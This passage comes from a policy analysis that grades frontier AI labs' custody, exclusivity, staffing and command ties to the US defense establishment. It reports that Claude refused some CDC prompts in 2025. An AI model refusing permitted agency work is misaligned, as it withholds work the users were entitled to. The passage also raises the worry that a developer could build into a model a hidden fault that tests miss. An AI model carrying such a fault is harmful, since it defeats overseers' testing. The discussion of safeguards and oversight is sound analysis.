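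In its briefs, the government emphasized a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The episode shows that a vendor's general settings can interfere with a public agency's work, but it is weak evidence of how Claude Gov behaves on a classified network.

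The government's remaining argument was about trust. A developer that can't touch a delivered model still trains the next one, and could in principle build in a fault that tests would miss. The court held that Anthropic's criticism of the department did not justify the designation on this ground. The technical concern is reasonable, but it applies to every vendor of a model too complex to inspect fully, and holding the weights does little to address it. The department's protection is that it can test an update and decline to install it.

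Anthropic's classified deployments therefore score 1 on custody. The government also set the timetable for ending the relationship. After the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the department gave itself up to six months to replace it. Anthropic had already offered to help with the switch.

OpenAI claims to have kept more control under its own 2026 agreement. Its models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices such as a drone's onboard computer, according to the company's account in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026). OpenAI also says that it operates and updates the classifiers that check the models' use, and that its cleared staff stay involved. It argued that these terms made its limits easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract.

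Claude Gov ran in Amazon's cloud and Anthropic still could not see how the military used it, so running in a cloud can't explain the difference. It would have to come from the classifiers and the cleared staff. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, but if the government must approve each update before it reaches the classified network, as it did for Anthropic, that discretion covers only what OpenAI offers, and the government decides what is installed. The redacted section on system oversight in OpenAI's amendment may settle this. Until someone publishes it, OpenAI's deployment also scores 1, with more uncertainty than Anthropic's.

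### What the Pentagon wants from future contracts

The department's August 2025 guide, *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, tells contracting officers how to plan for rights they might need beyond the standard ones. Trope counts nine references to retraining in the guide's 15 pages.

The guide's list of goals a program may have includes retraining a model on new data, letting the government or outside partners modify it, and moving it to other platforms or to allied forces. A program that expects to retrain or move a model should plan how to secure rights to the training data, the weights and the documentation. The guide classes weights as "model data" and notes that they determine whether the holder can maintain the model and modify its behavior.

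Trope's main criticism is that the guide never settles whether the developer, the department or a rival company working for the department would do the retraining. A developer might agree to do it itself but refuse to bid if a rival could do it, since the rival would then be working directly on the developer's most valuable product. Trope also imagines a model built only for aerial reconnaissance that someone later retrains to pick targets for an armed drone. A contract might forbid that use, but the developer would have trouble finding out if it happened.

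The findings in Anthropic's case make this worry more concrete. On a classified network, Anthropic's protections were the behavior it had trained into Claude and the promises in its contract. A right to retrain Claude would let the department remove the trained behavior, leaving only the promises, and Anthropic couldn't check whether those were kept.

The guide is advice to officials and does not itself transfer anything. It also tells them to protect privately developed technology, weigh the cost of the rights they ask for and explain why they want them. It acknowledges that the department may buy AI as a service, in which case officials might never handle the weights. A contract that follows the guide could score 1 if the developer does the retraining or the government paid for the model. It would score 2 if the department gained the right to alter a lab's general model as it wished.

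The state may be able to avoid dependence on a developer without taking over its model. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, worry that a supplier can shape military decisions by changing a model or threatening to withdraw it. They want the state to decide when to upgrade and to be able to return to an earlier version. They also want it to own the software around the model, including the logs and the rules for human approval, so that it can swap one supplier's model for another's. The paper is conceptual and promotes their own design, but does not test how well it would work. Still, the department already had control over upgrades with Claude, and such control fits comfortably within grade 1.

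### The security argument for state custody

A foreign state that copies a lab's weights gets the result of an enormous investment without paying for it. Aschenbrenner and RAND both doubted that companies could prevent this without government help. CSIS adds that unreleased weights are especially tempting to countries with less computing power. It cites FBI warnings that China and other states are targeting American AI companies, and OpenAI's reports of intrusions aimed at details of OpenAI's model designs.

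A government that sets out only to prevent theft of the weights can end up with custody of them. The best defenses against a foreign intelligence service include secret warnings about its methods, deep vetting of staff and isolated facilities, and governments have more of these than companies do. A government that supplies them will want to decide where the weights are stored and who can access them. Once it decides that, the lab can't freely move or use its own model, and the government scores a 3 on custody.

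The first step is stronger than the second. Defense contractors have held secret designs on their own premises for decades, under government inspection, without losing the right to run their other businesses. CSIS proposes an even lighter approach, in which the government would classify frontier AI as critical infrastructure. The labs would get threat intelligence and rapid assistance after an attack, and the weights would stay where they are. Supporters of custody can answer that ordinary contractor security is too weak for weights this valuable, and they may be right about a future model that could itself serve as a weapon. But they would still have to show why strict rules for a private site wouldn't be enough.

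A second objection is that model weights aren't always safer in government hands. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that it had obtained from the NSA. Moving every leading lab's weights to a single federal site would also give a spy or a disloyal insider one target instead of several.

Partnerships create new security risks. CSIS warns that each additional institution or cloud connection gives attackers another way in, and that hackers linked to China have already used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach valuable data. Air-gapped networks can also be breached, and the research systems around them are more exposed. Where commercial AI and nuclear work are mixed, officials might mistake an attempt to steal a company's model for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal, and their response could turn the theft into a crisis.

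The grade depends less on a security measure's purpose than on who can override it. A lab scores 2 if it accepts federal guards and vetting around its master copy of the weights but can end the arrangement. It scores 3 if it needs officials' permission to move the weights to a new data center, even if they have never refused.

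## Exclusivity and dependence

A lab can keep full custody of its weights and still have only one customer if a contract or an order forbids it to sell to anyone else. DuPont's plutonium plant at Hanford had only one customer because the government had decided so. Such a restriction moves the choice of customers from the company to the state, so it counts directly toward fusion.

People also call an arrangement exclusive when the state buys from only one lab, but this has nearly the opposite effect. The lab can sell to anyone while the government has no other supplier, so the lab can insist on its own price and terms. The government gains no veto, though its dependence may give it more reason to want one. In February 2026, when the Department of Defense had no working substitute for Claude on its classified networks, it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Officials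 might have seen less reason to do so if they'd had a second model ready.

Either side can also depend on the other without any exclusive term, as Lockheed Martin depends on the US government.

The grades for this test measure whether the government can reserve a lab's models for itself:

- Grade 0: the government buys the same models as everyone else.
- Grade 1: the government has a version that nobody else may buy, or its orders come first, but the lab's general models stay on sale.
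- Grade 2: the lab holds back a general model for the government under an arrangement that the lab can leave.
- Grade 3: the government can forbid the lab to sell a general model to others.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department also decided who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But it kept the models from foreigners rather than reserving them for the government, so its controls count only under the release test.

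No frontier lab is known to have reserved a general model for the state. Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil both score 1 because they are government versions of products that remain on general sale. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience" adapted to military needs.

An assessment should record dependence alongside the grade, because it affects how each side behaves in a dispute. Two useful measures are the share of a lab's revenue that comes from the government and the time the government needs to replace the lab. Dependence doesn't change the grade itself, because Lockheed Martin, which sets the baseline for grade 1, depends heavily on the government.

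### What share of a lab's revenue comes from defense

Each prototype agreement has a ceiling of $200 million over about two years, so a lab can receive at most about $100 million a year on average. Under OpenAI's original one-year schedule, the maximum would have been $200 million a year.

Labs often publish a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year. Anthropic's was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts it at roughly $9 billion at the end of that year. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualized revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion.

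Recorded revenue is a better basis where it exists. Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, puts revenue at $35 billion for the 12 months to September 30, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The same post quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of $4.6 billion for 2025. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.1 billion, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* covers the third quarter of 2026.

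| Lab and measure | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, run rate at start of 2025 | About $1 billion | About 10% |
| Anthropic, run rate at end of 2025 | About $9 billion | About 1.1% |
| Anthropic, 2025 revenue | $4.6 billion | 2.2% |
| Anthropic, revenue in the year to September 30, 2026 | $35 billion | 0.3% |
| OpenAI, annualized revenue for 2025 | Over $20 billion | Under 0.5% |
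| OpenAI, 2025 revenue | $13.1 billion | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four | $40 billion | 0.25% |

Only the first row shows a customer whose loss would have badly hurt Anthropic, and that figure was out of date by the time the company signed in July 2025. The later rows agree with Anthropic's own disclosure that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report.

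Lockheed Martin made 73 percent of its $71 billion in 2024 sales to the US government, according to its annual report. Dubach puts its government share at 92.5 percent, perhaps because he counts some sales to foreign governments. On either figure, Lockheed's government share is more than 70 times Anthropic's.

The government would have to add about $95 billion a year to Anthropic's present $35 billion in revenue to supply 73 percent of the total. The Department of Defense requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, and *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) points out that this covers much more than AI, including the drones themselves. Even if Anthropic won all of it, the department would supply about 28 percent of the company's revenue, a smaller share than Boeing already earns from defense.

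### What the calculation leaves out

Ceilings overstate the labs' defense income. The roughly $2 million committed to Anthropic at award was only 0.04 percent of its 2025 revenue.

Run rates are unaudited and can mislead when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was nearly twice the revenue it recorded for the year. According to Weiss Ratings, an investor newsletter, Anthropic also seems to have counted some sales through cloud partners at the full price the customer paid, while its peers counted only the part they kept. If so, the government's share of Anthropic's revenue looks smaller relative to OpenAI's than it would if both companies counted the same way.

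Indirect sales are the largest gap, because payments to Palantir for a system that includes Claude may not appear in Anthropic's figure for government contracts. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organizes intelligence for the military. Toh and Ayoub report that the department plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029. They also describe a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion that Google, Oracle, Microsoft and AWS share. In another case, the software company Applied Intuition plans to use an OpenAI model in a drone contest to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for the drones.

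No public source shows how much of this money reaches the labs, but for Maven the upper limit is $1.3 billion over about five years, or roughly $260 million a year. Even if Palantir passed the full annual amount to Anthropic, it would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. Classified spending by the intelligence agencies could add more, but outsiders can't estimate how much.

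The revenue share is also a poor measure of dependence for a lab that belongs to a larger government contractor. SpaceX now owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. According to Mint, SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business. SpaceX would have a lot to lose by defying the Pentagon over Grok, even if the Pentagon paid almost nothing for the model.

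Dubach expects the labs' dependence to grow. He argues that defense money is more predictable than consumer revenue and that classified work is hard to leave once a company has built a separate staff and secure facilities for it. His example is Lockheed, which took about 50 years to go from commercial aircraft to almost complete reliance on governments. But dependence can also fall. By his own figures, the government share of Palantir's revenue fell from 58.2 percent in 2021 to 53.7 percent in 2025 as its commercial sales grew.

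Anthropic's experience in 2026 is also evidence that it did not depend heavily on defense revenue. Harris and Cho record a revenue run rate of $14 billion on February 12, two weeks before the president ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and over $47 billion in May. Lockheed Martin could not lose its main customer and triple its sales in three months. Claude also became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the order. The order may still have slowed Anthropic's growth, since some defense contractors stopped using Claude and others waited to see what would happen.

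### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, admitted in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". According to Vincent, he called this a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes so often. The department had held agreements with four labs since July 2025, but these had not given its staff four models they could use for the same classified work.

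On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. More than three months later, officials were still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). The deadline passed in late August, and on September 10 Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

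The department confirmed on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic products. This was 220 days after the order and more than five weeks after the deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report, attributes the confirmation to a department official, who gave no reason for the delay.

The accounts conflict over Maven. Michael told reporters that everything on Maven had moved "months ago", and WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reported in May that Palantir had removed Claude from the department's platforms. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use in the week before the October statement, and sources described it as embedded in Maven. Palantir might have moved the main system early while some offices kept an older version.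 Michael had a reason to make the replacement sound easy, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors whose interests are unknown. October is therefore a safer date than Michael's for the end of the process, although it also depends on the department's own account.

Technical difficulty alone doesn't explain the 220 days. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's order, and analysts had good reason to keep a tool they knew during a war. In March, a court also blocked the president's directive. But officials had a direct instruction from the secretary and several willing suppliers, which should have made this replacement faster than most. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play".

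A lab that withdrew without notice would be harder to replace than one that left over several months. The department controlled the delivered copies of Claude, so it could keep using them while it tested other models.

Seven months is a damaging delay during a war, but it is short by the standards of defense procurement. Lockheed Martin won the F-35 contract in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Dubach had predicted that the cost of switching would become "close to prohibitive" once a model was part of classified systems. That did not happen with Claude, at least when three other labs had comparable models to sell.

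### From four labs to eight companies

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. It named seven companies that morning and added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) identifies the networks as Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are tiers for classified information. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the announcement presented having more vendors as a way to avoid being locked in to one.

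The four suppliers listed in July 2025 and the eight listed in May 2026 are not directly comparable, because the first list contained only frontier labs and the second also includes cloud and chip companies. Three of the original four labs remain on the second list, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (through xAI), while Anthropic is gone. Of the five additions, AWS, Microsoft and Oracle are cloud companies, though the first two also develop models. Nvidia is mainly a chip company, and Reflection is a young developer of open models.

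Several of the eight also depend on one another. An agency that buys an OpenAI model through Microsoft has two vendors but one developer, and would still need a new model if OpenAI stopped supplying updates. A better count would include only independently developed models that staff already use for a given task. That count is impossible from the announcement because officials did not specify the contract values, when deployment would begin or which models would go first.

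GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, shows that a promised choice of models can take months to arrive. When it opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, it offered only Google's Gemini. Officials promised that other models would follow soon. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026, nearly nine months later.

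By the autumn the department had real alternatives on both kinds of network. Having several suppliers makes any single lab less able to dictate terms, and it weakens the argument that the state must control a lab to be sure of having a model. But it also makes each lab easier to replace when it objects to a use, so it doesn't make the labs more independent of the state.

### Cheap offers to civilian agencies

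The GSA's nearly free offers of August 2025 brought the labs almost no income, so they could not have made a lab depend on the government. They may have made agencies more dependent on the labs, since staff who get used to a nearly free product may want to keep it when the price rises. Software companies often charge little at first for this reason.

On October 27, 2026, four days before Anthropic's offer was due to expire, the GSA announced a new agreement under which agencies pay for what they use at a 40 percent discount, with no minimum spending. Business Today reports that the agreement covers all three branches of the federal government and state, local, tribal and territorial governments. They can buy directly from Anthropic, through resellers, and increasingly through the major cloud platforms.

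The most important term for this test is that the agreement requires no minimum purchase. Anthropic therefore has no guaranteed income from it, and an agency can move to another lab without paying for unused service. The reported terms don't stop Anthropic from selling the same products to others, so the agreement scores 0 on exclusivity.

It could still make the government a much larger customer. Anthropic estimates that the discount could save the US government $1 billion. Saving that much would mean agencies paid $1.5 billion for use that would normally cost $2.5 billion. If they spent that $1.5 billion in one year, it would equal about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026. The estimate comes from the seller and covers no stated period, so the annual figure could be far lower.

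Civilian agencies were already using Claude more. Anthropic claims that weekly users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold from February to October, and that use across federal civilian agencies rose about twentyfold in a year. No one has independently checked these figures. If they are accurate, civilian agencies were probably becoming more dependent on Anthropic while the Pentagon was removing it. An assessment of dependence should therefore name the agency it covers.

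### Chips, power and permits

A critic could object that revenue is the wrong measure of dependence. A frontier lab needs enormous amounts of computing power, and the state influences the supply of chips, electricity and building permits. The state could use that influence to control a lab that earned nothing from defense.

Anthropic's commitments show how much it needs these supplies. The company owes around $450 billion under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi, and it can't cancel most of these agreements. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes another deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, with SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI. At full capacity Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is about 370 times the most its Pentagon agreement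 could bring in per year on average.

Almost all of this money goes to private companies, but several of them are also large government contractors. SpaceX, Google, Microsoft and AWS are on the Pentagon's May 2026 list. Officials who wanted to pressure Anthropic could try to do it through a supplier that needs their goodwill. There is no public evidence that they have, and the suppliers would have reasons to resist. Amazon, for example, expects at least $110 billion from Anthropic by 2036.

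The government also has direct means of pressure. It sets tariffs and export rules for chips, and it can use the Defense Production Act to put other customers' orders first. It controls access to federal land and some of the permits a data center or power line may need, though state and local authorities decide many of the others. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors about trade restrictions and about access to electricity and water, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that anyone has made a threat.

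The June 2026 export controls, which affected neither Anthropic's chips nor its defense income, are much better evidence for the general objection. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) presented the government's power to shut the company down as a risk for investors. Anthropic later told investors that similar actions could happen again. It also warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A government that supplies less than 1 percent of a lab's revenue can therefore still threaten much of the rest.

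The objection is right that a low revenue share doesn't prove a lab is independent. But a lab's need for chips and power isn't enough to show that it is already fused with the state. Steel mills and car factories also depend on permits, tariffs and the electricity grid, yet Washington doesn't choose their customers. Dependence on chips and power would raise a lab's exclusivity grade if officials withheld a chip license or a power connection until the lab agreed to reserve a model for them. No such bargain is publicly known.

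## Cleared staff, embedded engineers and shared command

A government with chips and electricity still needs people who can train a model. It can gain influence over those people by vetting them or by commanding them, and accounts of the labs' military work often conflate the two. Vetting an engineer for a security clearance lets officials decide whether she may see secrets, but they need command over her to tell her what to build. Many Lockheed Martin employees hold clearances, yet they take their orders from Lockheed's managers.

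Vetting and command therefore get separate grades.

| Grade | Cleared and shared staff | Joint command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No employee needs a clearance or works inside an agency | Officials direct none of the lab's staff and sit on no body that advises it |
| 1 | A team holds clearances for classified contracts, and some engineers work at the customer's sites | Officials supervise the contract, consult the lab, and give safety and security orders on military sites |
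| 2 | Vetting reaches researchers on general models under an arrangement the lab can leave, or a senior manager of the lab also holds a government post | Officials sit on a body that sets priorities for the lab's general work, but the lab can overrule it or leave |
| 3 | Officials decide who may do core research or lead the lab, even if the lab gives up classified work | An official, or a body on which officials sit, can give binding orders about the lab's general work |

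The condition about giving up classified work distinguishes a score of 3 from the requirements Lockheed Martin accepts. Lockheed's chief executive must hold a security clearance, or the company would lose its facility clearance. But the government does not choose the chief executive, and a company that does no classified work can appoint anyone.

### How far the vetting reaches

No frontier lab appears to publish the share of its staff that holds clearances. That figure would reveal more about a lab than about a traditional contractor. Anthropic, for example, gets less than 1 percent of its revenue from government contracts, so those contracts could not explain half its employees needing clearances.

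A more important question is whether the researchers who train general models need clearances. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, and the labs recruit worldwide. Requiring clearances for this work would force a lab to remove or reassign many of its researchers.

The head of a lab may not need a clearance. A company can place its secret work in a subsidiary and formally exclude the parent from classified information, so that the government vets the subsidiary's managers but not the parent's. OpenAI and Google both signed their 2025 defense agreements through public-sector subsidiaries. Those subsidiaries may serve that purpose, though companies also use them for tax and liability reasons.

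In June 2026 the government went further than any of this, without using clearances. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so officials were deciding who inside the lab could work on two of its commercial models. Anthropic therefore scored 3 on staff, at least for those models, until the controls ended.

In Anthropic's lawsuit over the supply-chain designation, the government argued that the company's foreign employees were a security risk. According to AI Chief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public-sector business, replied that its staff go through government clearance vetting. He said that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company where cleared staff had developed the models meant for classified systems. The company had already argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory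 and Injunctive Relief* (2026), quoted by longform.social, that the government had consistently granted its staff the clearances they needed.

Ramasamy probably meant that cleared people adapted Claude into Claude Gov, which is grade 1. He could also have meant that some of them helped train the general model, but that would still be grade 1 unless the government required it, since a researcher may get a clearance just to help with a contract.

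If officials could exclude a lab because foreigners work there, any lab that wanted defense business would have to vet its whole research staff, which would move it to grade 2. A federal judge overturned the designation in August, so the argument has not had that effect.

### What OpenAI is hiring for

Job advertisements are useful evidence because employers have to state clearance requirements to attract suitable applicants. OpenAI's advertisements suggest that it is building a classified-work department like those of large defense contractors. *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* is for someone to run security for sensitive compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, and for special access programs, each of which is restricted to its own list of people. The manager will oversee the construction and accreditation of secure rooms. Applicants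 must already have Top Secret eligibility, access to compartmented information and a current polygraph.

This manager will answer partly to the government as well as to OpenAI. OpenAI pays the salary, but the government customer designates the role, and the manager has authority to stop activity that breaks the security rules. Contractors with such programs routinely employ people on these terms, so the job fits within grade 1.

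OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a "high-volume" queue of clearance checks, access requests, visits and briefings, with a backlog to reduce. Quite a few employees must be going through the process, but the queue mixes too many kinds of request to show how many.

Some technical jobs also require clearances. OpenAI asks applicants for its *Applied AI Engineer Cyber Government* job to have a top-secret clearance, a full-scope polygraph and at least seven years of cybersecurity experience. It wants a cleared *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* to arrange tests of its models with security agencies. Technical staff on other teams will often design those tests and interpret the results.

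None of these people would train OpenAI's general models. The advertisements are only a sample of the company's jobs, but they support a grade of 1 on staff. An advertisement that required a clearance for work on the next general model would support a 2.

### Engineers in combatant commands

In its amendment of February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to embed cleared engineers in the military to help government employees install and use its system, according to The Intercept. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", and the clause gives combatant commands, service components and theater components as examples. A combatant command runs operations in a region, as Central Command does in the Middle East, or in a field such as cyber warfare. Components are the forces that the Army, Navy and other services supply to such a command. The clause therefore allows OpenAI's employees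 to work in headquarters that plan and direct strikes, and in other warfighting support settings that it doesn't list.

OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* probably advertises the same kind of job. A copy on the job site Teal, *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov*, adds that the engineer needs an active top-secret clearance or equivalent and will travel up to half the time.

Judged by precedent, the clause is ordinary. Manufacturers have long sent their own people to war. In 1944 Charles Lindbergh went to the Pacific as a civilian representative of United Aircraft, taught Army pilots to fly farther on the same fuel, and flew about 50 combat missions. Field representatives still maintain aircraft, radars and drones at bases abroad. Palantir made the title "forward deployed engineer" familiar by sending programmers to work beside its military and intelligence customers.

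The argument that it goes further is based on what the engineers do. A fighter manufacturer's representative keeps a finished machine running, and the pilot picks the target. An AI engineer may choose which data and instructions a model receives and how to test its answers. In a targeting system, those choices can affect which targets an officer sees first. Sophia Goodfriend's view that the labs are working in lockstep with the department applies more strongly to this work than to briefings and seminars, because the engineer is helping to shape a military decision.

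That is mainly influence over the military, though, whereas fusion concerns the government's power over the lab. The feedback these engineers send back to the lab is more relevant to fusion. The copy on Teal says that engineers will share "field signal that influences OpenAI's roadmap", and the cyber engineer is expected to use experience with customers to advise research teams. A general model could gradually come to reflect military needs even if no official asked for it. Aircraft representatives also send lessons back to the factory, but a fighter has few customers besides governments, while OpenAI also sells to the public.

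OpenAI can still ignore the feedback, and its engineers at banks and hospitals presumably send back plenty of feedback too. The clause scores 1 on staff unless the full text lets the department choose the engineers and decide where they go. It is unclear from the published wording who deploys them.

OpenAI also promises to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop" and presents them as a check on the department. Secrecy rules weaken this check, because an engineer who sees a forbidden use on a classified network may describe it only to someone with the right clearance and a need to know. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, but the executive who would decide may not be allowed to hear the evidence. The company needs at least one person who is cleared for the program and senior enough to act.

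### Who can give an engineer an order

Under ordinary procurement law, an OpenAI engineer working at a military headquarters reports to OpenAI, not to the officers around her. Unless a statute allows it, the Federal Acquisition Regulation generally forbids personal-services contracts, in which officials supervise a contractor's workers much as they would their own employees. An officer who wants her to do different work is supposed to go through the contracting officer, who takes it up with the company.

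There are exceptions on operations abroad. A standard defense clause requires contractor staff to follow a combatant commander's instructions on matters such as security, health and safety. Military criminal law can also apply to civilians who accompany the forces in a declared war or a contingency operation. A commander could therefore order the engineer into a shelter or off the base, but would normally have to go through the contract to have her rewrite software.

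OpenAI's agreement is an OTA, so these procurement rules don't apply automatically. A reader who gets the full text can check who supervises the embedded staff. If officers can assign the embedded staff's daily tasks, the arrangement exceeds grade 1 for that team, though the department would still have no command over the rest of OpenAI.

Officials sometimes write to a whole company as if they commanded it. When Defense Secretary Hegseth cut off Anthropic in February 2026, he directed that it "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, according to the company's complaint. Anthropic had already offered to help with an orderly transition, so this case doesn't show whether the order was binding. Observers can tell that only when a company wants to do something other than what it was ordered to do.

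### Detachment 201

The Army has given a few technology executives a place in its chain of command. In June 2025 it created Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) describes the unit as designed to "fuse" technical expertise with military innovation. On June 13 the Army swore in four lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who was then advising Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up.

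None of the four had a military background. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) describes a two-week training course and part-time pay of roughly $10,000 a year. Sankar, who had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before, pledged his pay to a charity for soldiers. A lieutenant colonel is senior in a regular unit but fairly junior inside the Pentagon. *Cloudflare, Facebook AI Research, and Sutter Hill execs join Det 201*, from The Executive Brief, an aggregator that draws on Business Insider, puts the minimum service commitment at only 112 hours a year, some of which members can do remotely.

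The officers advise the Army, which credits the first group with influencing work in areas including munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and drone defenses. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that they have embedded with units and helped the Army send software developers to operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division.

Critics have worried mostly about the companies' influence over the Army. OpenAI won a $200 million defense award three days after Weil was sworn in, and Meta announced a military partnership with Anduril shortly before Bosworth was. The timing is poor evidence of favoritism, at least for OpenAI, because a different part of the Defense Department made that award and was planning similar ones for other labs. But the Army had not thought through the problem of influence. In June 2025 its spokesman said only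 that the new officers would not make purchasing decisions, and Military.com reported that they would not recuse themselves from their companies' dealings with the department. Military.com interviewed almost two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides, and nearly all of them objected to how the Army had handled the launch, although they strongly supported bringing in technical talent.

The stated rules were much stricter a year later. An Army spokesman told DefenseScoop that members must confidentially disclose their financial interests and recuse themselves from any matter that affects them. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars the officers from choosing vendors. Sankar, for example, has helped with the Army's talent management and must stay away from AI programs. These rules protect the Army's purchasing but do less about the knowledge an executive takes back to his company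 after working with a unit. Outsiders also can't check the confidential disclosures.

The commission also gives the Army some power over the executive. He must obey lawful orders while on duty, and the Army can send him abroad. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, called the members "deployable assets". In a war or national emergency, the government could mobilize Bosworth and take him from Meta for months. But a military order has to relate to military duty. A general could order Lieutenant Colonel Bosworth to inspect a drone unit, but not to change Meta's next model. Bosworth's rank also gives him no authority to commit Meta to the Army's plans.

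Detachment 201 therefore scores 0 on command. It deserves a 2 on staff for Meta, because defense contractors employ many reservists but their chief technology officers do not normally hold commissions as advisers to the customer. Executives have held such commissions in earlier wars. David Sarnoff, who ran the Radio Corporation of America, a major military supplier, became a brigadier general in the Second World War after advising Eisenhower on communications. His company stayed private and kept its own management.

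The grade for OpenAI is lower now than in 2025. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) lists Weil as a former chief product officer of OpenAI, while a photo caption in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* puts him at Meta. Of the three officers who joined in June 2026, one came from Cloudflare, one came from the venture firm Sutter Hill, and one had a background at Facebook and Reddit, so none was then running a frontier lab. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* reports that the Navy is planning its own program. Grading a lab therefore requires checking where each officer works now.

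### Former officials on boards

Directors can overrule a lab's managers, so a former general on the board looks more like command than a part-time adviser does. Paul Nakasone led the NSA, the country's largest intelligence agency, and the military's Cyber Command until he retired from the Army in February 2024. That June he joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee. OpenAI later gave the committee the power to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, so Nakasone shared in decisions about release.

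But he shared in it as a director of OpenAI. The government did not appoint him, cannot remove him and cannot tell him how to vote. Retired career officers remain subject to military law, and the government can recall them to active duty in some circumstances. A recall would take Nakasone away from OpenAI's business but would not give the government control of his vote.

His background may still affect what OpenAI does. He knows the government officials it deals with, probably shares many of their assumptions, and can explain what they want before they ask. But the same is true of former officials at ordinary contractors. Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined Lockheed Martin's board in 2020, within months of retiring.

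Anthropic's experience suggests that appointing former national security officials doesn't make a lab obey the government. In 2025 Richard Fontaine, a former National Security Council official, joined the trust that helps elect Anthropic's directors, and Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary, joined a council that advises the company on national security. Six months after Shanahan's appointment, Anthropic publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms.

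People also move from industry into government. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used to work for Scale AI, and that the under secretary of the Army, Michael Obadal, came from Anduril. These careers are a reason to watch for conflicts of interest. The command test depends on whether a director is a serving official and whether the government has a right to fill the seat, as it might if it held shares with board rights.

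### What command looked like in the Manhattan Project

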